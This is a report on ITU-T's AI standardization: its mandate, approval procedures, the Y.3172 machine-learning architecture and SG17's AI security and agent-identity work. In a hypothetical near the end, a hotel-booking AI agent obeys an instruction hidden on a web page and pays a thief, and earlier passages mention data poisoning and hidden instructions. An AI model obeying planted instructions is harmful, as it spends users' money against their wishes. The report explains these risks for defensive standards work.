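# ITU-T's AI standards and the International AI Standards Exchange

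## What ITU-T is and how an AI Recommendation is made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It is based in Geneva and has 194 member states and three sectors. One sector manages radio spectrum and satellite orbits, another helps developing countries build networks, and the third, ITU-T, writes technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. These specify, for example, the format of international telephone numbers, how data is sent over optical fibre and how video is compressed. A growing number deal with artificial intelligence (AI).

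Companies and industry associations join ITU-T as Sector Members, while universities and smaller firms have their own membership categories. Member states keep political control, which they exercise at two conferences, each held every four years. The Plenipotentiary Conference, the Union's highest policy-making body according to ITU's *Virtual training on preparation of proposals for PP-26* (2026), last met in Doha in November 2026 (PP-26). The World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly (WTSA) sets ITU-T's own programme and last met in New Delhi in October 2024 (WTSA-24). Ten study groups, which are standing groups of experts, draft the Recommendations. Each covers its own field; for example, Study Group 13 (SG13) covers future networks, SG17 covers security and SG21 covers multimedia.

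AI for Good is a platform for finding practical uses of AI, which ITU began in 2017 and runs with other UN bodies. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), the Secretary-General counted over 50 UN partners for the platform, and more than 11,000 participants from 169 countries at the 2025 summit and the UN information-society meeting held with it. The platform also runs an almost daily webinar series, a start-up competition, machine-learning contests and skills training. Much of this has little to do with standards, and AI for Good cannot approve them.

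### From an idea to a draft

An idea for an AI standard may come from a summit workshop, a company's laboratory or a ministry. To get it onto ITU-T's programme, a member must submit it to a study group as a written contribution. Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024) calls the study groups' work "contribution-driven". In practice, if governments praise a topic in a resolution but no member submits a contribution on it, no work follows.

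When a subject is too new for drafting, a study group can first set up a focus group, a temporary body open to non-members that collects use cases, compares terms and looks for gaps in existing standards. ITU's *AI/ML (Pre-)Standardization* says that participation is free and that AI for Good gave rise to focus groups on health (with the World Health Organization), natural disasters, digital agriculture, autonomous driving, environmental efficiency and machine learning in 5G networks. Newer focus groups cover AI-native networks, under SG13, and embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI systems with a physical body, under SG21.

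A focus group cannot approve a Recommendation. It sends its reports to its parent group, whose members may use a report as the starting text for a standard, publish it as a technical report, or take no action on it. The focus group stage is optional, and a member with a mature proposal can go straight to the study group.

The proposers fill in a template giving the standard's scope, its relation to existing standards and the members who have committed to work on it. If the study group agrees, the proposal becomes a work item with an editor and a target date. Experts then revise the draft over several meetings, commonly for a year or more, and exchange letters with other study groups and outside standards bodies whose work overlaps. A work item is still only a plan and a draft, so the group can merge it with another, narrow it or drop it.

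### Two ways to approve

The approval procedure depends on whether the text has policy or regulatory implications. Texts on numbering, tariffs and charging count as regulatory by default, and most others count as technical unless the study group decides otherwise.

Technical texts go through the alternative approval procedure, set out in Recommendation A.8. When a study group judges a draft mature, it gives its "consent", and ITU posts the text for a four-week "last call", during which both companies and governments may comment. If nobody raises anything beyond typographical errors, the text becomes a Recommendation when the four weeks end. If substantive comments come in, the experts try to resolve them, and the revised text goes either to an additional three-week review or to the next study group meeting. At that meeting, the member states present decide after consulting the companies in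 the room. The text is approved unless two or more of them oppose it. When there are few comments, approval comes about two months after consent.

The traditional approval procedure, set out in WTSA Resolution 1, is slower and gives governments more power. The study group first "determines" that the draft is ready. ITU then consults all member states for at least three months on whether the group may consider the text for approval at its next meeting. At least 70 per cent of the governments that reply must agree. Approval at that meeting must be unopposed, so a single member state can block it. Companies can argue their case but cannot formally object. The procedure normally takes about nine months because it spans two study group meetings.

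A government that dislikes an AI draft therefore has a reason to argue that the draft has regulatory implications, because if the argument succeeds, the government can veto the draft. That argument is hard to make about a framework for placing machine-learning functions in a network, but easier to make about a text on digital identity or personal data.

Several regional groups of governments tried to amend Resolution 1 at WTSA-24. The main worry was a proposal to let regional groups write regional Recommendations. According to the Internet Society, the assembly left the resolution unchanged and asked ITU-T's advisory group to prepare agreed revisions for 2028. The assembly also made no changes to Recommendation A.1, which governs the study groups' working methods.

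### What legal force a Recommendation has

A Recommendation is not binding by itself. Each one has a foreword stating that compliance is voluntary. The word "shall" in the text marks a requirement that anyone who wants to claim conformity must meet, but nobody has to make that claim. Recommendations differ in this way from ITU's treaties, the Radio Regulations and the International Telecommunication Regulations, which bind the states that are party to them.

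Governments and buyers can make a Recommendation compulsory. A legislature or regulator can write it into national rules, for example as a condition of an operator's licence. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade encourages this by requiring members that regulate products to use relevant international standards as a basis for their rules, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards qualify. A ministry or network operator can also require conformity in a tender, and a supplier that does not conform loses the sale. Once the requirement is in a signed contract, failing to conform is a breach of that contract. The same Recommendation on AI could therefore be compulsory for a vendor in one country and optional in another.

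### The mandate and the phrase that limits it

ITU's authority to work on AI rests mainly on two texts. The first is *Resolution 214* (2022), which ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest. It provides that ITU should, "within its mandate and core competencies", continue its work on AI related to telecommunications and information and communication technologies (ICTs), and foster a telecommunications environment in which others can deploy AI. ITU may therefore work both on using AI to make networks more efficient and on the networks that AI needs. The operative part covers studies, information-sharing and capacity building, but does not mention AI standards as a task for ITU. The preamble acknowledges that other bodies are already developing principles and standards, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization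 (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

The standards mandate came two years later, in ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024). ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024) describes it as one of eight new resolutions at WTSA-24. The resolution's title covers AI technologies "in support of telecommunications/information and communication technologies", a negotiated phrase.

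WTSA-24, held in New Delhi, received three proposals for a resolution on AI. Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *Draft new Resolution [APT-AI]* (2024), dated 22 September 2024, came from the region's governments, and its title was about ensuring "artificial intelligence safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs". Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications' *Draft new Resolution [RCC-AI]* (2024), submitted in Russian, concerned an ICT environment to support AI. The title of the third, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), was almost word for word the one that the assembly adopted. By 20 October, four days before the close, the common text in ITU's *Draft New Resolution [AI]* (2024) already had the title that was adopted.

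Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's *List of APT Common Proposal (ACPs) and Status* (2024) marks the region's AI proposal "Agreed by Plenary". This is accurate only in the sense that the plenary agreed a text on the subject. The operative clauses changed a good deal:

| | Asia-Pacific draft | Resolution 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Main task of the study groups | Develop Recommendations on AI safety and trustworthiness in telecommunications/ICTs | Continue applying AI to telecommunications/ICTs when developing Recommendations |
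| Studies of risk | Risk assessment, adversarial attacks, bias mitigation | None named; security and reliability appear in a list of topics |
| Purpose of reviewing existing texts | To ensure safety and trustworthiness | To keep up with technological progress, opportunities and challenges |
| Accountability | Director reports progress to the next assembly | No report required |

Both versions were limited to telecommunications, so the Asia-Pacific governments had not asked ITU-T to write safety standards for AI in general. Their version made safety the object of the work, but in the final text safety appears only in the title of a UN General Assembly resolution that the preamble recalls. The preamble also mentions trustworthiness twice. Those mentions may matter because, as the Internet Society pointed out, members can cite preamble clauses to justify starting work in other meetings. Separately,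 the assembly told study groups including SG13, SG17 and SG20 (which handles the Internet of Things and smart cities) to coordinate their discussions of "trust" and "trustworthiness".

The phrase "in support of telecommunications/ICTs" clearly permits standards for AI that predicts congestion, saves energy in a base station or detects intrusions. It also permits work on securing AI systems that run inside networks. On a plain reading, it excludes standards for AI as a subject in its own right, such as a test of whether a general-purpose model can help somebody build a weapon, or rules for AI in hiring or policing.

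The boundary is loose, however. "ICTs" can include most of computing, and Resolution 101 lists "services and applications" and the Internet of Things among its examples. Neither resolution lists forbidden subjects. The Secretary-General's 2026 report to the ITU Council, the body of member states that oversees the Union between conferences, describes an SG5 standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, an SG21 standard on embodied AI, and SG17 work on the security of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on someone's behalf. All three have some link to ICTs but are far removed from improving a telephone network. In practice, the limit matters only if a member raises it as an objection to a new work item.

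### PP-26 and the dispute over ITU's reach

The Doha conference had six proposals to revise Resolution 214. In *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, published on CircleID a week before the conference, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski called five of them modest. These came from the African, European and Arab groups, from Australia, and from China, India and Viet Nam jointly. By his account, the sixth, from the United States, would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns and barred ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. Rutkowski opposed it and noted that the United States and Canada had helped propose the original resolution in 2022.

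The conference closed on 27 November 2026 with 158 states signing its Final Acts. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists among the agreed priorities promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", along with support for international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs and for skills in developing countries. The wording on standards stays close to the old telecommunications formula, but the wording on the use of AI has no such qualifier and could be read more broadly. Both come from a summary, and a resolution may be narrower. ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorized users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. In early December 2026 no text of a revised Resolution 214 was public, so the fate of the American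 proposal was not publicly known.

The best-known case against a larger ITU concerns a separate matter, the Internet's technical management. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the open development of the Internet, objects to governments moving that management into a body where only governments decide. Engineers, companies, civil society and governments now share it across several organizations, including ICANN, which coordinates key parts of the domain name system. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) credits this "multistakeholder" arrangement with the Internet's success, and opposes proposals that could affect the Internet's underlying architecture or fragment it. The organization also opposed reopening negotiations on the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty whose last revision, in 2012, divided governments over provisions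 on the Internet. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reported that an African proposal filed two days before PP-26 would have changed how ITU reviews that treaty.

None of this is an objection to AI standards as such. The Internet Society observed that the text of Resolution 101 was narrower than several of the proposals and contained no new work items on the Internet, and it advised keeping watch. Its argument would apply to AI standards only if an ITU-T draft began to prescribe Internet protocols or identifiers. Standards on how AI agents find and recognize one another could conceivably do this.

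Governments that want ITU-T to do more on AI begin with the risk to networks. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity argued in its 2024 draft that malfunctioning or misused AI could damage the integrity of telecommunications, that AI crosses borders and so needs common testing methods, and that developing countries risk falling behind without help. ITU appeals to developing countries because every member state has a seat and a vote, whatever the size of its technology industry. The weakness is the risk of duplicating work by ISO and IEC, which already write general AI standards. The draft did not explain which safety problems are specific to telecommunications and which ITU-T would be solving a second time.

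If Rutkowski described it correctly, the American proposal was the one aimed at AI. It would have let ITU-T standardize machine learning in networks but blocked related policy work. ITU already does some of that policy work as part of the joint secretariat of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office. ITU scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva. But ITU's role in the secretariat comes from a General Assembly resolution, which an amendment to Resolution 214 would not have repealed.

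## How a focus group's work on machine learning became Recommendations

ITU-T began working on machine learning in networks in November 2017, when SG13 created the Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G (FG-ML5G). This was almost seven years before Resolution 101. Networks constantly produce data such as signal measurements and traffic volumes. Machine-learning software can find patterns in these data and use them to predict faults or adjust settings.

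### Ten specifications

ITU-T's *Terms of Reference* tasked the group with finding gaps in existing standards and drafting specifications for architectures, interfaces and data formats. The group made decisions by consensus. It had one year, which SG13 could extend. SG13 did so, and ITU-T's *Focus Group on Machine Learning for Future Networks including 5G* dates the group's activity from January 2018 to July 2020.

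The group drafted ten specifications. By August 2020, SG13 had approved three as Recommendations and one as a supplement, an informational document that sets no requirements (ITU-T, 2020). The other six were still under consideration, and most became Recommendations over the next four years.

| Focus group specification | Outcome in SG13 | Approved or published |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Y.3172 | 22 June 2019 |
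| Use cases | Supplement 55 to the Y.3170 series | October 2019 |
| Levels of network intelligence | Y.3173 | 2020 |
| Data handling | Y.3174 | 2020 |
| Marketplace for models | Y.3176 | 29 September 2020 |
| Serving (deploying) models | Y.3179 | April 2021 |
| Sandbox | Y.3181 | September 2022 |
| Managing network slices end to end | Y.3182 | After July 2020 |
| Orchestrator | Y.3187 | September 2024 |
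| Network slicing assisted by customer industries | None under that title | – |

A network slice is a virtual network that an operator sets aside for one kind of use, such as factory machinery. SliceNet, a European research project, contributed the specification on managing slices. The specification's title is nearly identical to that of ITU-T Y.3182, *Machine learning based end-to-end multi-domain network slice management and orchestration*, and the link between the two is inferred from this similarity. If the inference is right, eight of the ten specifications became Recommendations.

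The time it took to turn the focus group's work into Recommendations varied widely. Its architecture document, dated January 2019, became a Recommendation five months later under the alternative approval procedure. The orchestrator specification reached SG13 in July 2020 and took more than four years to become one.

Some of the series began outside the focus group. The first text, ITU-T's *Requirements for machine learning-based quality of service assurance for the IMT-2020 network* (2018), was not one of the ten. (IMT-2020 is ITU's name for 5G.) Y.3177, on managing network resources and faults, and Y.3178, on setting up services, grew out of contributions that members sent directly to SG13. The focus group brought in people from outside the membership. By August 2019, more than 30 students were working on about 20 projects in the group, according to ITU-T's *Results of ITU's work on machine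 learning for 5G networks* (2019).

### Y.3172 and the machine-learning pipeline

The central text is ITU-T's *Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks including IMT-2020* (2019), or Y.3172. It names the parts of a machine-learning system in a network and describes how they fit together, but does not prescribe an algorithm. It groups its requirements under five headings: correlating data from different sources, deployment, interfaces, declarative specifications and management.

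The ordinary network, whether 5G or Wi-Fi, is the "underlay". A pipeline, a sandbox and a management subsystem sit on top of it. Because these are separate from the underlay, the same design can serve different network technologies. Y.3172 defines a pipeline as a set of logical nodes that together form a machine-learning application. A logical node is a function and need not be a separate machine, so one server could host several nodes, or an operator could spread them across a country.

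*Unified architecture for machine learning in 5G and future networks* (2019), the ITU-T focus group's forerunner to Y.3172, describes seven nodes. An operator might use them to predict congestion in the cell covering a football stadium and move some phones to neighbouring cells before calls start to fail.

The source is whatever produces the data, in this case the phones, which measure signal strength, and the base station, which counts users and traffic. The collector gathers these data and can also configure the source, for example by instructing phones to report more often. The pre-processor discards faulty readings and combines thousands of reports into one load figure per minute. The model uses those figures to predict that the cell will be full in ten minutes unless a fifth of the phones move.

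The prediction then passes through the policy node, where the operator limits what the model can do to a live network. ITU-T's example is allowing major upgrades only at night or when traffic is low. At the stadium, the operator might forbid moving a phone during an emergency call, or moving any phone into a cell that is already 80 per cent full. The distributor then identifies the equipment that must act and sends it instructions. The equipment that carries them out is called the sink. Here it is the stadium's base station, which changes its settings so that phones at the edge of the cell switch to a neighbouring cell. Since the base station is also a source, the effect appears in the next round of measurements.

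### Stating the goal, placing the pipeline and testing it

An operator starts the process with an "intent", a statement of what it wants done but not how. For the stadium, the intent would name the cells, the kind of prediction and the time limit, but not the servers or network functions to use.

The machine learning function orchestrator (MLFO) reads the intent and builds the pipeline. It chooses where each node runs, connects the nodes, monitors them and replaces the model if its performance drops. The forerunner gives the example of an application that predicts users' movements. The source is in a radio unit close to the antenna, the collector and pre-processor are in a unit that controls several radio units, and the model is in the core network. The stadium could use the same layout, because ten minutes' warning leaves plenty of time for data to travel. A model that had to react within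 milliseconds would need to run near the antenna.

The forerunner left a common language for writing intents for further study. Without one, an orchestrator from one supplier may be unable to interpret an intent written for another's. ITU-T's *Architectural framework for machine learning function orchestrator in future networks including IMT-2020* (Y.3187, 2024) returns to intents with requirements for managing them and an appendix on the information they contain.

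The sandbox is an environment for training and testing models and evaluating their effects on the network before they affect live traffic. It can be a small real network or a simulator. For the stadium, engineers could replay data from past matches, simulate a larger crowd than any on record, and check whether relieving one cell overloads the next.

Operators have good reasons to want this. ITU-T (2022), the draft that became Y.3181, says that a model can do well in tests and still fail on new data, and that a system that learns by trial and error will try poor settings before it finds good ones. Several such systems sharing the same resources can also work against each other. The draft treats some temporary loss of performance as unavoidable, but says operators may find it unacceptable for services that need very high reliability and very short delays.

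A sandbox's usefulness depends on how closely it imitates the real network, and the draft is fairly weak on this point. It requires checks that the simulated network is operating correctly. But when the sandbox generates simulated data, the draft only recommends taking into account the data quality that models need, and a supplier can ignore a recommendation and still claim conformity.

Other Recommendations add detail to the framework. Y.3174 deals with data that arrive in different formats from different equipment. *Machine learning marketplace integration in future networks including IMT-2020* (2020) covers catalogues where an operator can obtain trained models, each listed with its author, version, licence, inputs and outputs. *Architectural framework for machine learning model serving in future networks including IMT-2020* (2021) covers preparing a chosen model for where it will run.

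### Y.3173: six levels of network intelligence

Y.3173 gives operators and suppliers a scale for how far a network runs itself. It divides the work into five tasks: translating an operator's wishes into instructions (demand mapping), collecting data, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. A network's level on the scale depends on whether people or the network do each task.

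| Level | System alone | People and system | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | – | – | All five tasks |
| L1, assisted | – | Action, data collection | Analysis, decision, demand mapping |
| L2, preliminary | Action | Data collection, analysis | Decision, demand mapping |
| L3, intermediate | Action, data collection | Analysis, decision | Demand mapping |
| L4, advanced | Action, data collection, analysis, decision | Demand mapping | – |
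| L5, full | All five tasks | – | – |

At L3, the stadium's network would measure the load and move the phones by itself, but engineers would still help interpret the forecast and decide on the move. An assessor rates workflows, such as planning and maintenance, and parts of the network separately before giving an overall level, so one automatic function does not make a network L4. The levels measure how the work is divided between people and the network, not how well it is done, so a network that made bad decisions without human help would still count as L5.

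### Who uses the standards

Vishnu Ram, an engineer who contributed to the work from India, noted in a January 2024 talk, *How to mess up a standardization opportunity* (Ram, 2024), that Y.3172 had been one of ITU-T's most downloaded new standards. A later slide on gaps included the questions "Implementations?" and "Monetising?".

Researchers have built on the framework. Wilhelmi, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2019), in *A Flexible Machine Learning-Aware Architecture for Future WLANs*, adapted it to Wi-Fi. They argued that its modular design suits home networks, which lack the central computing power of a mobile operator, and gave numerical results for one use case. *Usage of Network Simulators in Machine-Learning-Assisted 5G/6G Networks* (2020) worked out how to connect simulators to the sandbox, and *Towards autonomic orchestration of machine learning pipelines in future networks* (2021)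 dealt with the orchestrator. Some of this interest comes from inside the project, since Ram co-wrote the Wi-Fi paper and both he and Wilhelmi were named contacts for the sandbox draft.

ITU organized most of the demonstrations. In 2020 it ran a competition on applying its architecture in 5G networks, and several hundred students and professionals had signed up by August. LYIT, a technical institute in Ireland, set a task on the orchestrator. A related coding contest, the Build-a-thon, has drawn more than 100 participants since 2020, and its code is on GitHub. In one project, entrants worked on a test network with a 5G core, a robotic hand and a touch-sensitive glove. Such projects show that people can build parts of the design, but not whether those parts would work reliably for years in a commercial network.

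No operator appears to have announced a commercial network built on Y.3172. In its March 2026 account of the study groups' AI work, ITU mentioned an "ML5G toolkit" from SG2 but no operator that uses it.

One explanation is that operators take their designs from elsewhere, above all from 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for 4G and 5G. Phones and base stations from different makers work together because they follow 3GPP's specifications, so a supplier has a strong commercial reason to follow them too, and no comparable reason to follow Y.3172. 3GPP has also done its own work on machine learning, including the *Study on Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2024). A third design comes from O-RAN, an industry effort to let operators combine radio equipment from different suppliers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and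 Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022) describes how O-RAN divides machine learning among a data host, a training host, a serving host and an application that uses the model. These have much the same functions as ITU-T's nodes, under different names.

The focus group did not intend its framework to replace 3GPP's. Its examples use 3GPP protocols and network functions, and it hoped that 3GPP and others would reuse its general solutions. SG13 notified two 3GPP groups of the approval within a week (ITU-T, 2019). Wilhelmi and colleagues also considered the two bodies' work complementary, because most of 3GPP's work concerned centralized data collection and analysis. A 3GPP network could therefore match Y.3172 even if nobody cited the Recommendation.

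That makes commercial use hard to rule out, but it also weakens the case that the standard made a difference, because a supplier that reached a similar design through 3GPP did not need ITU-T. Better evidence would be a 3GPP specification that adopts parts of Y.3172 or a tender that requires conformity with it. For now, the objection looks right about what operators buy, but Y.3172 has had a clearer effect on research and teaching.

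### The health group's different outcome

ITU also ran a Focus Group on AI for Health with the World Health Organization (WHO) from 2018 to 2023. The group produced reports on subjects such as ethics, regulation and the evaluation of medical AI, and WHO published the work on regulation in 2023. No set of Recommendations comparable to the Y.3170 series followed.

Instead, the work continued as the Global Initiative on AI for Health. ITU (2025) reported that the initiative had restructured itself and adopted a roadmap to promote standardized guidelines and wider participation. Its workshop at the 2025 AI for Good summit covered strategy, use cases, intellectual property and traditional medicine, according to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025). In March 2026, ITU still classed the initiative as pre-standardization.

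The difference probably comes largely from who would use each group's work. SG13's members include the companies that build networks and the ministries that regulate them, and they could take over the machine-learning group's drafts with some editing. Hospitals and medical regulators are mostly outside ITU-T and look to WHO for guidance, so a count of Recommendations may understate what the health group achieved.

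### What SG13 is working on now

SG13 has since used the same route for autonomous networks, which monitor, repair and reconfigure themselves. It set up a focus group in December 2020 and later approved the group's architecture as Recommendation Y.3061.

The current Focus Group on AI-native networks is at an earlier stage. Y.3172 adds machine learning to an existing network, whereas this group is studying how the architecture would have to change to make full use of AI. BharatNet's *Next Step in AI Application in Telecommunication* reports that India's telecommunications standards centre hosted the group's third meeting in New Delhi.

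SG13 is also developing a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecoms, a common way to compare models' performance in that field. An ITU report described it as ongoing in March 2026, so buyers could not yet cite it as a standard in a tender. The report also listed communication and collaboration between AI agents among SG13's subjects, but did not identify an approved Recommendation on either.

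## AI security, the identity of AI agents and authentic media

SG17, ITU-T's security group, has made less progress on AI than SG13. By December 2026, it had approved little on the subject and had several drafts awaiting a decision. It had also started dozens more drafts since early 2025, many of them about AI agents.

### Using AI for security, securing AI and showing that it is trustworthy

The work covers three tasks. The first is using AI for security, for example by training software to notice when somebody logs in with a stolen password. The second is securing AI systems against attackers, who might add false examples to a system's training data or hide instructions in a web page that it will read. The third is showing that an AI system is trustworthy by giving outsiders evidence, such as test results, that it behaves as its supplier claims.

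Success at one task does not carry over to the others. A program that catches most intruders may be easy to fool with specially crafted traffic, and a well-defended chatbot may still give bad advice.

| SG17 text | Subject | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| X.1753 | Data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure | Using AI | Approved December 2025 |
| X.2214 | AI-assisted checks of whether apps follow their privacy policies | Using AI | Determined |
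| X.2211 | Security requirements for AI systems | Securing AI | Determined |
| X.2212 | Security of federated machine learning (training across separate data holders) | Securing AI | Determined |
| X.2213 | Security of generative AI application services | Securing AI | Determined |
| X.S-AIA | Security requirements and guidelines for AI agents | Securing AI | Work item |
| XSTR.AI-GSB | Security benchmarks for foundation models | Trustworthiness | Technical report, agreed June 2026 |
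| XSTR.ltf-AAI | Survey of trust frameworks for AI agents | Trustworthiness | Work item |

The four determined drafts still need approval. On 9 October 2026, ITU posted the English text of its consultation with member states about them. The earliest likely opportunity for approval is SG17's next full meeting, from 20 to 29 January 2027.

ITU-T has done least on trustworthiness. Its most relevant approved text, F.748.77, belongs to its multimedia series. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes it as a general framework of criteria and procedures for assessing the large models that underlie many AI services. Such a framework helps testers examine the same things, but a buyer cannot tell from it alone what result is good enough. SG17's report on benchmarks sets no requirements, and SG17 is still drafting its methods for evaluating agent security. ITU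 also held two workshops on testing trustworthy AI at the 2025 AI for Good summit.

The study groups are still discussing what "trust" means. After the 2024 assembly told them to coordinate, SG13, SG17 and SG20 asked for a joint group on the subject. ITU's *Terms of Reference of the Joint Correspondence Group on Trust* (2025) sets out the group's remit.

### What X.1753 asks for

ITU's *Executive Summary* (2025) of SG17's April 2025 meeting lists X.1753 as determined, and *TSB Circular 97* (2025) records its approval on 11 December. The listed supporters of X.1753 are two Chinese operators, China Telecom and China Unicom.

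The Recommendation concerns systems that collect and process large amounts of data from many sources. CADE's *ITU standard outlines how machine learning can strengthen data security* lists threats from outside attackers, weaknesses in the system and misuse by insiders, at any point from collecting the data to managing it. The text suggests using machine learning in addition to encryption and access controls, with models that find and classify sensitive data, detect unauthorized access, monitor activity and adjust security settings as risks change. An operator might train a model on how its support staff normally use customer records, so that the model raises an alarm when one account copies thousands of them at night.

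X.1753 also sets out principles for using machine learning in this way: obey the law, keep data reliable, avoid unfair outcomes and make decisions explainable. CADE describes the text as guidance and doesn't mention a compliance test or separate roles for operators, suppliers and auditors. An auditor could check whether an operator monitors access to its data, but without a threshold would find it much harder to check whether the monitoring is fair or its explanations are adequate.

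X.2211 may be easier to test, because it contains requirements. According to ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2026), it covers an AI system's whole life, from planning and data preparation through training and deployment to maintenance. It adds detailed requirements to the high-level measures in ISO/IEC 27090 and takes its model of an AI system from ISO/IEC 27091. This partly answers the worry that ITU-T duplicates ISO and IEC's work, if the extra detail is useful.

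### The June 2026 meeting

SG17 met in Geneva from 1 to 10 June 2026. South Korea's science ministry said afterwards that it had secured approval for 14 new projects on AI, 6G security and digital identity, according to Telecompaper's *Korea advances AI and 6G security standards at ITU-T meeting*. This approval allows drafting to start. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) of the meeting records 71 new work items from all members, 52 of them intended as Recommendations. SG17 accepted 91 per cent of the proposals it received, so approval is not hard to get.

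Finishing a Recommendation takes much longer. X.2211 entered the work programme in September 2023 and was still awaiting approval more than three years later. Drafts can also fail. The June meeting dropped two work items and declined to approve X.2210, a guideline on digital watermarking that SG17 had determined six months earlier. The meeting approved ten Recommendations under the traditional procedure, but judging by their titles, none was about AI security.

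SG17 divides its work among standing teams called Questions, and in April 2026 it created one for AI security, Question 16. In June this team took on 18 new items. Twelve are draft Recommendations, and SG17 plans to put all of them through the slower traditional procedure. The other six are technical reports, which need only the study group's agreement.

One of the reports will assess the offensive cyber capabilities of large language models. SG17 accepted this work even though it comes close to the general testing of AI that Resolution 101 appears to leave out. Another report will examine how to control agents that behave in unintended ways, drawing on the test results that AI companies publish with their most advanced models.

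Work on agents accounts for much of the growth. ITU's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026), a letter to the bodies that develop Internet protocols, lists 25 work items on agentic AI, 17 of them new in June. SG17 had not approved any of them.

### The focus group on trust and identity

SG17 also approved a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA), which ITU (2026) launched at the AI for Good summit on 9 July. Most systems for proving identity online assume either a person or software that does the same job every time. An AI agent plans its own steps, may call on other agents, and may act across several companies and countries in one task. According to ITU's terms of reference for the group, existing frameworks do not fully cover this, which leads to inconsistent decisions about whom to trust. The terms also identify the problem of deciding "whether, and under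 what conditions, that entity should be trusted to act".

The group plans to produce:

- agreed terms, use cases and a roadmap for later standards;
- architectures for identifying agents, finding them and controlling them while they run;
- frameworks for how trust in an agent begins, changes and ends;
- machine-readable formats for exchanging information about trust;
- criteria and benchmarks for assessing agents.

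An annex suggests more specific studies. One would examine how to record a person's delegation of authority to an agent. Another would examine whether X.509, ITU-T's standard for the digital certificates used by secure websites, can be extended to agents. A third would look for security gaps in open-source agents.

The terms of reference exclude AI governance, the content of national digital identities and the protocols that agents use. Excluding protocols should reassure people who fear that ITU-T will start to prescribe how the Internet works. This exclusion may be hard to maintain, though, because the group will still design architectures for agents to discover one another, and someone must eventually turn those architectures into protocols.

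The group reports to SG17, whose June record named Debora Comparin of Thales, a French technology company, as chair and Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as vice-chair. By the launch, Comparin had a co-chair, Amir Banifatemi, and ITU was still choosing the rest of the leadership (Davison, 2026, *New ITU initiative to build trust in AI behaviour and identity*). Comparin also chairs the part of SG17 that handles digital identity, which should make it easier to turn the group's results into work items.

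ITU announced a first meeting in Paris in November 2026 and a second in Geneva in January 2027. SG17's earlier letter had listed Paris as "to be confirmed". No public report of the Paris meeting appears to exist, so it is not known whether it took place or what it decided.

### Why identity is not enough: an agent makes a payment

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to book a hotel in Lyon and lets it spend up to €200. The agent chooses a room and asks her bank to pay €180. The bank first checks a digital certificate, which shows that the request comes from this agent and not an impostor. It then reads a signed record of the delegation, which shows that she authorized the agent to pay for a hotel. Finally, the bank confirms that €180 is within the limit.

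While comparing hotels, the agent reads a page on which a thief has hidden an instruction telling AI agents to send a deposit to a certain account. The agent sends the money to the thief, and every check succeeds because the right agent made the payment, for the right person and within its limit. Its certificate would have looked the same if the booking had been honest.

*Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector* (McConvey, 2026) describes a gap between an agent's identity and its authority. The Lyon payment shows a further gap, between the authority an agent has and how it will use it. The limit kept the loss to €180 but did not make the agent any better at recognizing fraud.

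To prevent the payment, the bank would need evidence about the agent's behaviour. It might notice that this agent normally pays hotels and has never sent money to a private account, and ask the customer to confirm. The focus group's suggested studies include both a baseline of normal behaviour and triggers for human intervention. But if the bank asked about every payment, the agent would save the customer little time. The terms of reference address this difficulty by calling for oversight that does not become "operationally prohibitive at scale".

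An agent's past behaviour can also mislead, because its supplier may replace the model overnight and the new version may behave differently under the same name and certificate. SG17 has started work on a data format that would link an agent's identity to its model and to whoever controls it. A bank could then at least see that the model had changed and demand new evidence.

### Authentic pictures, sound and video

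The AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration works on ways to verify where a recording came from and to detect deepfakes. ITU, ISO and IEC lead it with other standards groups. ITU reported that the collaboration released a map of existing standards and a policy paper in July 2025.

The map sorts standards under five headings: content provenance, trust and authenticity, asset identifiers, rights declarations and watermarking. A provenance standard lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of who made a file and what changed. Anyone can check the signature, but a screenshot loses the record, and even an intact record cannot show whether the photographer staged the scene. A watermark is a signal within the image or sound, so it survives copying better, but heavy editing can damage it, and a forger can use a generator that does not add one.

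A deepfake detector looks for traces of AI generation in the file, so it does not need the forger's cooperation. However, it gives only a probability and may do badly on output from an unfamiliar generator. Detection has no heading of its own in the map. SG17 began drafting guidelines on detecting AI-generated content in 2025 and a method for evaluating deepfake detectors in June 2026. These would help a newspaper or court compare products, but neither is finished. The failure of X.2210 also left a gap in SG17's work on watermarking. The meeting record contains no reason for the failure.

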